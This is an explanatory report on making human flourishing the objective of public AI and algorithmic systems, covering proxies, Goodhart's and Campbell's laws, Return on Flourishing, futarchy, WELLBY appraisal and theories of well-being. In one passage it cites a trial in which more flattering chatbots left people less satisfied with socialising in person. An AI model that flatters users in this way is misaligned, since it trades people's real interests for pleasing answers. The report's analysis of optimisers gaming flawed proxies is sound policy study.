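# Human flourishing as a target for public AI systems: choosing metrics democratically and the risks of proxies

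## Targets, metrics and proxies in public AI systems

Human flourishing means a person's life going well in all its aspects, of which happiness is only one. Some researchers now propose it as the aim that AI systems should serve, including the systems that governments use. The proposal combines well-being research, in which researchers have spent decades working out how to ask people about their lives, with an engineering practice in which software searches through many options for the one with the highest score. Most of the difficulties come from this combination, because software can raise only a number, and a number that stands for a good life can rise without people's lives getting better.

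A public AI system is an AI or algorithmic system run by or for a public body to rank, allocate, recommend or plan. Examples include a scoring system that orders applicants for social housing and a program that drafts a hospital's appointment schedule or a city's budget. Even a simple system counts if it compares options by a standard that somebody had to choose.

### The objective of a budget program

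That standard is the system's objective, the quantity its builders design it to maximize. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* describes the objective function as the code that defines how good a hypothetical output would be, and calls it the machine translation of a human goal. The post is undated, and Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose funders include large technology companies.

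Suppose a city has £10 million to divide between a telephone advice line, at £5 a call, and home visits to isolated older people, at £50 a visit (the figures are invented). Officials ask a program for the best division and tell it to maximise the number of contacts between residents and services. Moving £50 from the telephone line to home visits loses ten calls and gains one visit, so the highest-scoring budget puts everything into the telephone line, which pays for 2 million calls and no visits. The program has found the best budget by the only standard it was given, under which a call about bin collection counts the same as an hour with a lonely widower.

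The officials could patch the result by reserving some of the money for visits. They could also change the objective, for example to average life satisfaction, measured by asking residents to rate their lives as a whole, usually from 0 to 10. Unlike before, the program would then need an estimate of how residents would answer under budgets the city has never tried.

An indicator is one measured quantity, such as self-rated health or the poverty rate. A metric is an indicator, or several combined, that people use to judge or steer decisions. The poverty rate in a statistical yearbook is an indicator. It becomes a metric when a council grades its welfare office by it, and part of an objective when the council's software searches for the budget that lowers it most. Optimisation pressure is how hard a system or institution searches for ways to improve a metric. This pressure differs across the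 three uses even if the figure is identical, and it is close to zero for the yearbook.

In this report, a metric is democratic when its content or weights come from a public process such as a vote, a consultation or a deliberating panel. In the city's case, residents rather than the budget office would decide whether to count contacts, life satisfaction or something else, and how much weight to give each.

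### Why flourishing enters only through proxies

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something that nobody can measure directly. Definitions of flourishing differ considerably, but almost all of them make a proxy necessary. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, adopt a definition from the work of Tyler VanderWeele, in which a person flourishes to the degree that every part of their life, including their surroundings, is good. They add that flourishing is an ideal people move towards and never fully reach. Flourishing in this sense cannot be measured directly, so they propose to approximate it by combining people's own reports with behavioural and administrative records and data on their surroundings.

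For a possible budget *x*, let *F(x)* be how well residents' lives would go under it, *M(x)* the average life satisfaction that a survey would then find, and *P(x)* the program's advance prediction of that average. The city cares about *F*, but the program chooses the *x* that makes *P* largest. *P* can differ from *M* because the model predicts badly, and more survey data will usually help with that. *M* can differ from *F* because satisfaction is only part of a good life, because some residents never answer surveys, or because people grow used to bad conditions and rate them favorably. Collecting more answers to the same question does not close this second gap.

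The program would still rely on proxies even if a good life were simply one that the person living it finds satisfying. Life satisfaction would then be the target itself, which would remove part of the gap. But the number on the form would still be a report, given on one day by the people who chose to respond, and the program would be working from a prediction of that report.

Facebook's changes to its News Feed, which the Partnership on AI post reconstructs, show how many proxies can separate a ranking system from the well-being it is meant to improve. Facebook is a company, not a government, but the case is unusually well documented. In late 2017 it took up research suggesting that contact with friends on social media can improve well-being, while passive scrolling can worsen it. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, therefore gave product teams the goal of more "meaningful social interactions".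 The company surveyed a panel of thousands of users to find out which interactions were meaningful, trained a model to predict such interactions, and used the predictions to rank posts. The ranking was thus based on predicted survey answers about interactions that, according to research on other data, tend to go with well-being.

Facebook estimated that related changes to its video product cut the time people spent on the site by about 5% in one quarter, or some 50 million hours a day. A company seeking only attention would be unlikely to choose such a change. But Facebook published no account of the effects on well-being, so it is unclear whether anyone was better off. Users had supplied the training data but had no say in the choice of metric. The Partnership on AI post says the public needs to be involved in that choice, but acknowledges that it is unclear how to ask a billion people.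 A city has fewer people to ask and already has some ways of asking them, including elections and council meetings.

Proxies can still be legitimate. A budget program without a proxy for flourishing will maximise something else, as the telephone line shows. The post defends well-being metrics similarly, arguing that large-scale optimisation is already happening and that declining to examine its targets is also a choice. The harder problem is that a proxy may stop tracking what it stands for once people act on it, even if it was accurate when they only observed it.

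### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement of that problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they began to guide policy by the quantity of money in the economy. Money can be measured in several ways, some of which include interest-bearing deposits. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that a central-banking blog reproduces without a byline, each country chose the measure that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income in money terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust might have explained some general weakening, but the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen.

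At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, said that a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when authorities try to use it to control something. This had happened to one of his own findings. In 1970 he and his colleagues had found a fairly stable relationship in Britain between the public's holdings of money, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used the finding to argue that it could drop direct limits on lending and rely on interest rates. After the reform in 1971, banks began to compete for deposits by offering better rates, and in 1972 and 1973 the broad measure of money grew far faster than the relationship implied. The narrower measure behaved much as before. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called running the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy". Critics blamed lax policy for the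 surge, but Goodhart attributed much of it to the reform, which had changed how banks behaved and so undermined the regularity on which it relied.

When authorities change how they exercise control, the people they control have reason to change their behaviour. Economists call this the Lucas critique. *Goodhart’s law* adds that authorities who have announced a target want to be seen to meet it, and may overlook manipulation that lets them claim success. A city that promised a rise in life satisfaction would face the same temptation.

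The original law is weak evidence. The same account describes it as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Somewhat firmer support comes from the economist Andersen's comparison of developed economies, summarised in the Reserve Bank of Australia paper *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*. In each country, the measure of money that policy targeted behaved differently from the other measures, which suggests that people responded to the targeting. However, a difference in behaviour is a much weaker result than the collapse the law describes.

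The best-known wording of the law came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is credited to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) examines the spread of procedures for assessing teaching, research and administration in British universities. She argued that audit "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits". Her version extends the law from statistical relationships to measures of any kind. It also allows no exceptions, whereas Goodhart had described a tendency. It is more defensible to say that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people use it as a target.

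Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, reached a similar idea independently and probably earlier, since versions of it go back to 1969. In the mid-1970s he stated it as two "pessimistic laws", at least for the United States. The more people use a quantitative social indicator for social decisions, the more it will come under pressures that corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to track. Goodhart's remark was about a relationship that stops holding, while Campbell's claim includes damage to the thing being measured, which for a measure of flourishing would mean people's lives.

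One of his examples was an experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind. The contractors were paid according to how much each pupil's test scores rose, and they taught the answers to questions on the final test. As a result, the scores no longer measured what the children knew, and the children had spent their lessons on the wrong thing. When an outside evaluator exposed the practice, the contractors replied that the contract had defined the goal as higher scores on that test. They were right in the literal sense, much as the budget program was right about the telephone line.

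Campbell called his evidence predominantly anecdotal. He also observed that some indicators, including the American census and cost-of-living index, seemed relatively immune to distortion, and he urged researchers to find out why. The two laws are therefore best taken as warnings about a common failure. They don't establish how often it occurs, how large it is, or that every target must spoil its measure. Both laws were also about people's behaviour, whereas a program that searches through budgets can find options where a proxy diverges from what it is meant to measure, even when no resident or official reacts to the proxy. Researchers have since obtained formal results on when this happens.

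### Why the question arises now

Human flourishing became an aim of official AI policy in the United States before there was an agreed way to measure it. Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes it national policy to sustain American dominance in AI "in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". The order defines only one term, artificial intelligence, by reference to an existing statute. It does not define flourishing, specify an indicator for it or rank the three aims.

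The order concerns AI policy at large, not the objective of any particular system, and one would not expect a one-sentence statement of policy to include a statistical index. But agencies have to apply that sentence. President Trump directed them to review actions taken under his predecessor's AI order, identify any that might be inconsistent with the new policy or present obstacles to it, and suspend, revise or rescind them, or propose to do so, as appropriate under the law. An official who applies that test to flourishing has to use her own idea of what it is. The order creates no enforceable rights, so nobody can rely on it to challenge the result in court. A further order in December 2025, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), built on the first. Its opening sentence justifies American leadership in AI by national and economic security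 and by dominance across many domains.

Public agencies have been handing allocation decisions to systems with much narrower targets than flourishing. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) describes agencies that ration scarce resources by judging how deserving people are or how much risk they face, and that increasingly use algorithms to make these judgements. A risk score may be a sensible way to decide whom to help first, but it predicts only a particular kind of trouble, and a person can avoid that trouble while her life goes badly. The paper also observes that research on these systems has concentrated on whether the models are accurate, reliable and fair. Like other work, it calls for evaluating agencies' algorithms as policy interventions in the places that use them. Such evaluation matters for any flourishing target, because a model can predict a poorly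 chosen target very well.

Ruan and colleagues claim that most AI systems optimise narrow proxies such as engagement, productivity, efficiency or financial return. They offer no survey of systems to support this, and for government the claim is plausible but not established. Costs and throughput (the number of cases an office completes) are obvious candidates for a public system's objective, if only because offices already record them. The three researchers, two at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program and one at the advisory firm WTW, want flourishing to become both a primary test of AI's success and a "governing objective function" for AI systems. They acknowledge that they have not calibrated their weights on data or tested the framework in the field. They also say that the public must help specify it and that it is not ready to run on its own as an AI system's reward.

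A public body that wants to close this gap first has to decide what the metric is for, because a figure that informs a council debate can be much rougher than one that a program maximises. It then needs a conception of flourishing, a way to ask the public what should count, and a rule for combining the answers. It has to test whether the resulting measure tracks how well people's lives are going, and work out what will happen when software and officials start optimising for it. It then needs safeguards in case the measure is wrong, and has to decide who has the authority to change it.

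## Deciding what role a flourishing metric should play

A council that measures average life satisfaction can use the figure in at least three ways. It can make the figure the objective of its budget program. It can use it as one test among several, rejecting any budget that would lower life satisfaction and choosing among the rest on cost, legality and political judgement. Or it can publish the figure and let residents and councillors argue about what to do.

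The same flaw in the figure does much more damage in some of these roles than in others. Suppose the survey misses people who live in care homes. A program that maximises the survey average will take money from care homes whenever the money would help anyone the survey reaches, because cuts there never lower the score. If the council only tests budgets against the figure, some bad budgets get through, but a councillor who notices the care-home cut can still vote against it. If the council only publishes the figure, a care-home manager has time to point out the omission before anybody acts.

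Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) uses well-being figures in the last of these ways. It publishes 59 measures side by side without combining them into a total. ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK measures of National Well-being* (2026), released in June, reported broadly stable incomes, worsening health over the long term and a stronger sense of belonging to the neighbourhood. About one adult in four found it difficult to get by. In September, ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) reported growth in GDP per head alongside worse figures for young people outside education and work. A minister who thinks the growth matters more than the worse figures for young people has to say so and defend that view. If the measures were combined into a single total, the choice of weights would settle the question, and few people would look there.

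### Return on Flourishing

Ruan and colleagues' framework, published in August 2026, uses flourishing both as an objective and as a test. It starts with the Flourishing State Vector, six numbers that measure the physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being of each person or organisation. Spiritual well-being covers meaning, purpose and hope, religious or otherwise, and planetary well-being covers the condition of the natural world. Each number would draw on both surveys and records. The relational number, for instance, might combine people's reports of loneliness with data on volunteering.

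They then condense the six numbers into one score:

*F* = ω₁*PW* + ω₂*EW* + ω₃*FW* + ω₄*RW* + ω₅*SW* + ω₆*PLW*

The letters stand for the six kinds of well-being in the order above, and the weights ω add up to 1. (This *F* is a computed score, not the *F(x)* of the earlier budget example.) In a second formula, *F* is a weighted sum over people, and ω also stands for those weights. But a city has to make two separate decisions: how much weight to give loneliness relative to debt, and whether a gain for its worst-off residents counts for more than the same gain for everyone else.

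Return on Flourishing (RoF) divides the change in the score by the resources spent, by analogy with return on investment:

*RoF* = Δ*F* / *C* = (*F*ₜ₊₁ − *F*ₜ) / *C*ₜ

Suppose a home-visit scheme costs £2 million and the city's *F* rises from 6.00 to 6.04 over the year. The return is 0.02 points per million pounds. Taken literally, the formula attributes the whole rise to the scheme, even if an economic recovery or other events contributed. In their text, Ruan and colleagues ask for a comparison with what would have happened without the intervention, which is the right quantity but much harder to estimate. A ratio also favours small projects. A £10,000 lunch club that raises *F* by 0.001 has five times the return of the home visits but only a fortieth of the gain.

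The last formula turns the score into an objective for AI systems:

*R* = α*Π* + β*F*

Here *Π* is whatever the system would otherwise maximise, such as profit, engagement or output, and α and β are weights. Ruan and colleagues expect β to approach 1 in an economy that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across the board, or better) has made abundant. They do not say what happens to α, and how much flourishing counts relative to *Π* depends on both weights and on the units of *Π* and *F*. If *Π* is profit in pounds, *F* runs from 0 to 10, β is 0.99 and α is 0.01, an extra £1,000 of profit adds 10 to *R*, while lifting the whole population from the worst possible score to the best adds 9.9.

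Alongside the formulas the paper has a rule for approving AI systems, with five conditions. An organisation should ordinarily adopt or expand a system only if:

1. its RoF is positive compared with doing without the system;
2. no important dimension falls below a threshold agreed beforehand;
3. no group that the system substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss;
4. the result holds up under other weights, measures, time horizons and assumptions about cause;
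5. the system does at least as well as feasible alternative designs.

The thresholds and weights should come from the people with a stake in the outcome, from ethical and legal requirements, and from deliberation, not from the organisation deploying the system alone. RoF should serve as an aid to decisions, "not as an autonomous scalar objective" whose pursuit overrides rights and duties.

In a hypothetical example of the rule, a company introduces generative AI into work that affects about 2,000 roles. It does so one business unit at a time over twelve months, so that units still waiting can serve as a comparison. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers report less autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. An ordinary business case would count this as a success, but under the five conditions the system does not automatically pass. The company has to redesign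 it, for instance by guaranteeing retraining or giving workers a say in the workflow, and then measure again.

This approval rule is hard to reconcile with the objective *R*, because it exists to stop gains in one part of life from offsetting serious losses in another, which a weighted sum allows. With equal weights, a change that adds 3 points of financial well-being and removes 2 points of relational well-being raises *F* by a sixth of a point. A system maximising *R* would choose that change, but a reviewer applying the second condition might have to reject it. Builders could write the thresholds into the system as constraints, but the formula has none. The timing differs too, because people apply the approval rule when they decide whether to deploy a system, whereas an objective shapes each of the thousands of choices the system makes afterwards.

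The conclusion calls for embedding flourishing "directly into the objective functions" of economic and technological systems, and describes the need as immediate. But the remark about β and the paper's caution about an untested framework fit another possible reading, in which the objective is a plan for the distant future and the approval rule is guidance for now. The approval rule is better developed than the objective. A council could try it on a housing or scheduling system next year, with staggered introduction and published thresholds, without needing the formula for *R*.

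### Futarchy

The American economist Robin Hanson would tie policy much more closely to a welfare measure. In 2000 he proposed a form of government he called futarchy, with the slogan "vote on values, bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, such as GDP adjusted for things it leaves out. Speculators would then bet on how each proposal would affect the measure, and the government would adopt the proposals that bettors expect to raise it.

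In the home visits example, *W* is the city's average life satisfaction three years from now, divided by ten so that it lies between 0 and 1. In one market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays £*W* if the council adopts the scheme. If the council rejects it, the organisers cancel every trade and return the money. Someone who expects *W* to be 0.74 with the scheme will buy below 74p and sell above it, so the price should settle near the traders' joint estimate of *W* if the scheme is adopted. In a second market, traders buy and sell the same contract, but the organisers cancel the trades if the council does adopt the scheme. Prices of 74p and 72p would mean that traders expect life satisfaction to be 0.2 points higher with the scheme than without it, and the council would go ahead. Three years later, statisticians measure *W* and the organisers pay out on the contracts that weren't cancelled.

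Prediction markets are attractive because anyone with relevant knowledge, whether a district nurse or a statistician, can profit by revealing it. A lobbyist can still praise a useless scheme, but pushing up its price costs him money, which better-informed traders stand to win.

But a conditional price forecasts what will accompany a policy, which can differ from what the policy causes. Suppose the visits have no effect, and the council tends to adopt such schemes when the local economy is healthy. Let *W* be 0.76 in good times and 0.70 in bad times, which are equally likely, and let the council adopt the scheme in 80% of good times and 20% of bad ones. Then *W* averages about 0.75 when the council adopts the scheme and 0.71 when it does not. If traders price both contracts perfectly, the prices will differ by almost 4p in the scheme's favour, even though it has no effect.

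Futarchy partly avoids this bias because market prices make the decision, so no councillor's hunch about the economy affects it. If traders already know everything that influences adoption, they learn nothing new from adoption itself. The bias returns if someone with private information can delay, amend or block a proposal. A more reliable remedy is to decide a small share of cases by lottery and settle bets only on those, since a lottery's outcome is unrelated to the economy, but the city would then sometimes have to adopt a scheme that traders expect to do harm. A budget program trained on past budgets has the same problem even without betting, because earlier councils also chose their budgets for reasons connected with how residents were faring.

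The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that voters can separate values from beliefs as the slogan requires. A resident's view of whether life satisfaction should be the measure may well depend on what she thinks a government would do to raise it. Other critics warn that the markets could be manipulated, or that they could have too few traders, particularly for the small decisions that take up much of a council's time. Futarchy also needs a very good welfare measure, because nobody later checks whether the winning policy is acceptable on other grounds.

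### The WELLBY and other tests

The British government already puts a price on life satisfaction, in a more modest role. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the manual officials use to appraise spending proposals, starts with market prices and uses other methods where prices are missing or misleading. In one of these, wellbeing valuation, analysts use life-satisfaction surveys to estimate statistically how people's ratings vary with their circumstances, rather than asking them how much a park or a job has improved their lives. Such studies find, for example, that unemployed people are less satisfied with their lives than people in work, and that lost income explains only part of the difference.

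The unit is the WELLBY, a one-point change in life satisfaction for one person for one year. OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* gives the official value as £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a low estimate of £10,000 and a high estimate of £16,000. The figure comes from HM Treasury's 2021 *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal*. In June 2026, an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update that guidance, and Reeves pointed to the 2021 document and February's new Green Book (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026). Analysts who want a value in today's money therefore have to adjust the 2019 figure themselves.

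Suppose the city sends a visitor every week to 1,000 isolated older people. At £50 a visit this costs £2.6 million a year (all figures here are in 2019 prices). Suppose too that the visits raise life satisfaction by 0.3 points on average. For comparison, World Wellbeing Movement's *UK Wellbeing Report* (2026) associates becoming widowed or unemployed with an average drop of 0.7 points. The calculation is then

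0.3 points × 1,000 people × 1 year = 300 WELLBYs

300 × £13,000 = £3.9 million

The benefit is one and a half times the cost. It is £3 million with the low value and £4.8 million with the high value, so the benefit exceeds the cost across the official range.

A weekly call to the same people, at £5 each, would cost £260,000 and would match the visits' ratio of benefit to cost if it raised life satisfaction by just 0.03 points. The £13,000 doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies both sides. The result depends on whether the calls achieve slightly more or slightly less than 0.03 points, and surveys are poor at detecting effects of that size. Stutzer (2019) observes in *Happiness and Public Policy* that a question about life as a whole responds weakly to any single change, so researchers need either a very large effect or a very large sample.

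London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* (2026) describes value for money under the Treasury's new edition as a balanced judgement that considers risk and unpriced effects as well as the benefit-cost ratio. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* (2026) adds that a ratio below one does not automatically mean poor value, and that the Treasury does not simply rank projects with different aims by their ratios. The Treasury had to clarify this because decision makers were still giving the ratios too much emphasis. A metric introduced as one test among several can evidently become the deciding one without any change in the rules, because a number is easier to defend in a meeting than a judgement.

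Ruan and colleagues raise a different concern, that the WELLBY's single rating of life satisfaction can hide a decline in one part of life. The home visits might please people while displacing visits from their neighbours. An appraisal that reports WELLBYs alongside a few separate measures, such as contact with friends, would show this.

*Optimising for happiness in EU technology policy to repay public subsidies for AI*, a 2026 working paper by researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, argues that the European public subsidises AI through tax breaks, land, water, electricity and looser regulation, and gets few promises in return. It proposes that before governments grant or extend a subsidy, they should require the company to predict measurable benefits for public happiness, and then hold it to that prediction. The paper concentrates on three conditions that psychologists link to happiness: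 relatedness (lasting bonds with other people and with nature), competence (meeting challenges effectively) and autonomy (acting from one's own conviction).

The proposal uses happiness as a condition for receiving money. Nobody would program a chatbot to maximise it, despite the word "optimising" in the title. A faulty measure is therefore less of a risk to this proposal than to the formula for *R*. The condition would still be difficult to enforce because national happiness changes for many reasons. A company could blame the economy for a missed forecast, or take credit for a recovery that helped it meet one. The condition would be enforceable only if subsidised products reached some regions or groups before others, as in the staggered rollout for RoF. Governments would also need to set the baseline themselves, since companies would choose one that is easy to beat.

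### The procedural objection

All these proposals assume that a government that knew how to raise well-being should use that knowledge to choose policies. Economists who study politics have questioned this assumption. *Happiness and Public Choice* (Frey and Stutzer, 2010) first presents the case for maximising happiness. Surveys of life satisfaction track other signs of a good life reasonably well, including sleep, sociability and the opinions of friends. Adding up everybody's happiness counts each person equally, whereas the market prices behind GDP mainly reflect the wishes of people with money to spend. Richard Layard, a British economist and the best-known advocate of happiness as the aim of policy, also argues that some public choices, such as how to treat criminals, seem to need an overarching goal because general principles give so little guidance.

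Frey and Stutzer's main objection is that a government which maximises measured happiness turns citizens into "metric stations", who report how they feel while experts calculate policy from the reports. But people also care about how decisions are made. Frey and Stutzer call the satisfaction of taking part in fair procedures procedural utility, and trace it to needs for autonomy, relatedness and competence, the same three conditions that the Oxford researchers use.

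The best evidence that having a say has value apart from the result is an experiment by the economist Benjamin Olken in 49 Indonesian villages, which Stutzer summarises. It randomly assigned villages to choose local development projects either through representatives or by a direct vote of all villagers. The two methods produced much the same projects, but villagers who had voted were far more satisfied with the choice, expected to benefit more from it and more often thought it fair. This is good evidence that having a say increases satisfaction with the decision itself. The evidence on satisfaction with life as a whole is weaker. An earlier study by Stutzer and Frey found that direct democracy goes with higher life satisfaction, more so for citizens than for foreign residents, who enjoy its results but cannot vote. That is a correlation, and citizens differ from foreigners in many other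 ways.

Advocates of maximisation can partly answer this objection by treating procedural utility as a kind of well-being, so that a good metric would include it and a good maximiser would hold more votes. But a vote gives people a say because its result is binding. If the budget program overruled the residents whenever their choice scored badly, they would soon notice and lose the benefit of voting. To keep that benefit, the government has to accept some decisions that lower its score on everything else, and it is then no longer maximising the score in any ordinary sense.

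Some questions also fall outside any such calculation. Frey and Stutzer ask whether a government may hand out happiness pills, or lower people's material hopes so that they appreciate what they get. Both could raise the index, but citizens should decide whether they are acceptable when they make the basic rules, ideally before anyone knows how the rules will affect them personally. People may also care about something else more than happiness. A single mother, for example, may put responsibility for her children ahead of how she feels. A broad measure of flourishing handles this last problem better than a measure of happiness because it can include character and relationships, but it doesn't resolve the question about the pills or citizens' loss of a say.

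Frey and Stutzer add that governments would manipulate an index that mattered and that citizens would slant their answers. They would have researchers compare institutions, asking for instance whether people are more satisfied under one fiscal constitution than under another, and give the findings to voters and parties to debate. They do not want to return to maximising GDP. Stutzer accepts appraisals that compare well-being gained per pound and objects only to letting total happiness decide.

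The evidence also gives him a practical reason. One study found that an extra year of compulsory schooling after a British reform in 1972 made people more satisfied with their lives, and a later study found that it made them less satisfied. Higher cigarette taxes seem to have made likely smokers happier in the United States and less satisfied in Europe. A maximising program needs a single number for each effect, and whichever number its builders enter will bias every later budget. Councillors in a debate can hear about both schooling studies and ask why they disagree.

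### The planner and the citizen

*Respecting the subject in wellbeing public policy* (Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues, 2022) traces the dispute to two standpoints. Most advocates of well-being policy inherited the first, the social planner's, from economics. On this view, an impartial expert outside society measures everyone's welfare and picks the policies that raise the total most. Politicians make the value judgements when they set the goal, and the rest is technical. From the second standpoint, the citizen's, people disagree about what counts as well-being, so experts have to work it out together with the people concerned. Fabian and colleagues favour coproduction, in which citizens, practitioners and academics share power over the definition and the measures. In their example, residents of a county full of retirees may have little interest in attracting employers, even if that goal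 is popular in the wider region.

Asking the public to define a metric is not enough to take the citizen's standpoint. Under futarchy, elected representatives define the welfare measure, and citizens then have no further part in choosing policy unless they bet in its prediction markets. Stutzer argues that when officials ask people how much each group should count and then maximise the weighted result, people have supplied another input to the calculation but still have no say over policy. A democratic metric can therefore leave residents as passive as an expert's metric would if the council treats their answers as permission to maximise it.

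The economists Paul Frijters, Andrew Clark, Christian Krekel and Layard, advocates whom both critiques quote at length, want government to adopt life satisfaction as its metric "until a better one comes along" and to keep a public, regularly revised list of each policy's estimated effect on it. Everyone could then inspect the evidence behind a decision and contest it, which is an advantage over relying on ministers' hunches. But the list invites argument about policies' effects and hardly any about whether life satisfaction is the right goal. Advocates also point out that people misjudge their own interests, and the planner's methods can expose such mistakes. Fabian and colleagues themselves cite "scared straight", a programme widely believed to keep young offenders out of crime until a randomised trial found that it did the opposite.

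Frey and Stutzer doubt that politicians have much reason to act on a happiness calculation. The World Wellbeing Movement, which campaigns for well-being policy, reports from data for 1996 to 2025 that governments win a larger share of the vote when well-being is higher, even after allowing for the usual economic measures. If so, politicians do have a reason to care how people's lives are going. But the finding supports the critics about equally well, because it suggests that elections already reward governments for well-being without an official index to maximise.

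Fabian and colleagues accept that the planner's approach is sometimes appropriate, because participation is slow and expensive and only important decisions justify it. Participation also suits local questions better than defence or national statistics. It matters most where one person's gain depends on what others do, because people then have to negotiate, and adding up their separate ratings can't replace that. By these criteria, a hospital could reasonably let a program maximise a fixed score when filling cancelled appointments, provided that staff can step in. A program that divides £10 million between lonely pensioners and everybody else meets all the conditions for the citizen's approach. It would serve the city better by showing residents the probable effects of several budgets, including those on life satisfaction, and leaving the choice to their elected council.

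## Choosing what flourishing means

A council that compares budgets by their effects on residents' lives needs a view of what makes a life go well, whether a program or the councillors choose the budget. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an essay by writers with a background in AI, surveys the main philosophical theories and finds no consensus. It concludes that work can go ahead anyway, because people agree on many ingredients of a good life, such as close relationships and meaningful work. This is reasonable, but an allocation system has to choose between people who lack different ingredients, and the theories differ on how to make that choice.

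### Five accounts and one flat

Suppose a city has one vacant ground-floor flat and four applicants. Mr Ahmed lives up two flights of stairs, and climbing them causes back pain that spoils most of his days. Ms Brown is comfortably housed, but she has wanted to live in this building since childhood and wants the flat more than the other applicants do. Mr Davies has slept on his brother's sofa since his divorce and rates his life 3 out of 10. Mrs Clarke, who is 79 and uses a wheelchair, lives on the third floor of a building without a lift. She has hardly been outdoors in two years, rates her life 8 out of 10, and is on the list only because her niece filled in the form.

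Hedonism holds that well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering. A program based on this view would predict how each applicant would feel from day to day, and would probably give the flat to Mr Ahmed. The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want real friends and achievements as well as the feelings they bring.

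A council would face a milder version of this choice if it could give lonely residents an AI companion instead of a visitor. A hedonist council would choose the companion if it felt as good and cost less. In Harvard Gazette's *The things that money can't buy*, VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, argues that companions who never cause friction weaken people's capacity for human relationships. A hedonist could accept this as a reason for caution if the loss made people lonelier later. There is a little evidence that it might. Ruan and colleagues cite a three-week trial in which people assigned to more flattering chatbots ended up less satisfied with socialising in person.

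Desire-satisfaction theories hold that people do well when they get what they want, however they feel about it, so the flat goes to Ms Brown. Many economists use this account because choices are evidence of what people want. A program would still have to compare the strength of different people's wishes, and the usual measure, how much each person would pay, favours richer applicants. A deeper objection is that people can want things that do them no good, often through ignorance. Builders could count only the wishes applicants would have if they were well informed, but someone would have to guess those wishes because nobody has expressed them.

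On a life-satisfaction account, applicants decide for themselves how much home, health or company matters, and report only an overall rating. Mr Davies's rating has the most room to rise, and he gets the flat if the program predicts that it would raise his rating more than anyone else's. But a rating depends on the standard the applicant uses. Mrs Clarke's 8 may mean that her life is good, or that she has stopped comparing it with one in which she can go to the shops.

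Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as health, friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Mrs Clarke lacks exercise and company, which should help her claim. But if the program predicts that she would seldom go out even if she lived on the ground floor, it may rank Mr Davies above her because his children could stay with him again. Critics object that such a list can count a change as an improvement even when the person doesn't care about it, and that somebody has to write the list for everyone else.

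The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has argued since 1979 for judging people's situations by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. Someone who fasts and someone who starves are equally hungry, but only the person fasting could eat. On this account, Mrs Clarke has the strongest claim to the flat because it would enable her to go out, however often she did. The practical objection is that records show what people do but seldom what they could have done. A program that has only a record of a resident never visiting the library can't determine whether she dislikes reading or can't get down the stairs.

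### Adaptive preferences

Mrs Clarke has a weak claim to the flat under the first three accounts, because she is in no pain, hardly wants it and is satisfied with her life. Philosophers say people have adaptive preferences when they lower their hopes to fit their circumstances. Sen's best-known evidence is a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although the widows were generally more deprived. Sen took this as a sign that the widows had come to regard bad health as normal. One survey this old can't rule out other explanations, such as the widows being more reluctant to complain to an interviewer.

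This creates a perverse incentive in an allocation system. If the program distributes flats by what people want or how satisfied they are, Mrs Clarke's claim weakens and the city's figures look better the longer the city leaves her on the third floor.

Adaptation can also be a real improvement. People who become disabled often find new aims and friendships, and an official who dismissed their satisfaction as false would be insulting and often wrong. A rating of 8 doesn't show which kind of adaptation produced it. A housing officer can find out more by taking Mrs Clarke to see the flat and asking her again, which a program that ranks applicants from their files does not do. If she still prefers to stay where she is, she has turned down a real option, and even a defender of capabilities has good reason to accept her decision.

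### VanderWeele's six domains

The most widely used measure that is explicitly about flourishing is a list of this kind. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) divides flourishing into six domains and asks people to answer two questions about each on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Domain | What the two questions cover |
|---|---|
| Happiness | Satisfaction with life as a whole; how happy the person usually feels |
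| Health | Physical health; mental health |
| Meaning | Whether the person's activities are worthwhile; whether they understand their purpose in life |
| Character | Whether they always act to promote good; whether they can give up happiness now for more later |
| Relationships | Contentment with friendships and relationships; whether these are as satisfying as they would like |
| Financial stability | How often they worry about monthly expenses; how often they worry about safety, food or housing |

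The index is the average of the twelve answers. A ten-question version omits the two questions about money, since financial security may be a means to a good life rather than part of one. Ruan and colleagues treat it as a means. VanderWeele and colleagues take no position and publish results for both versions.

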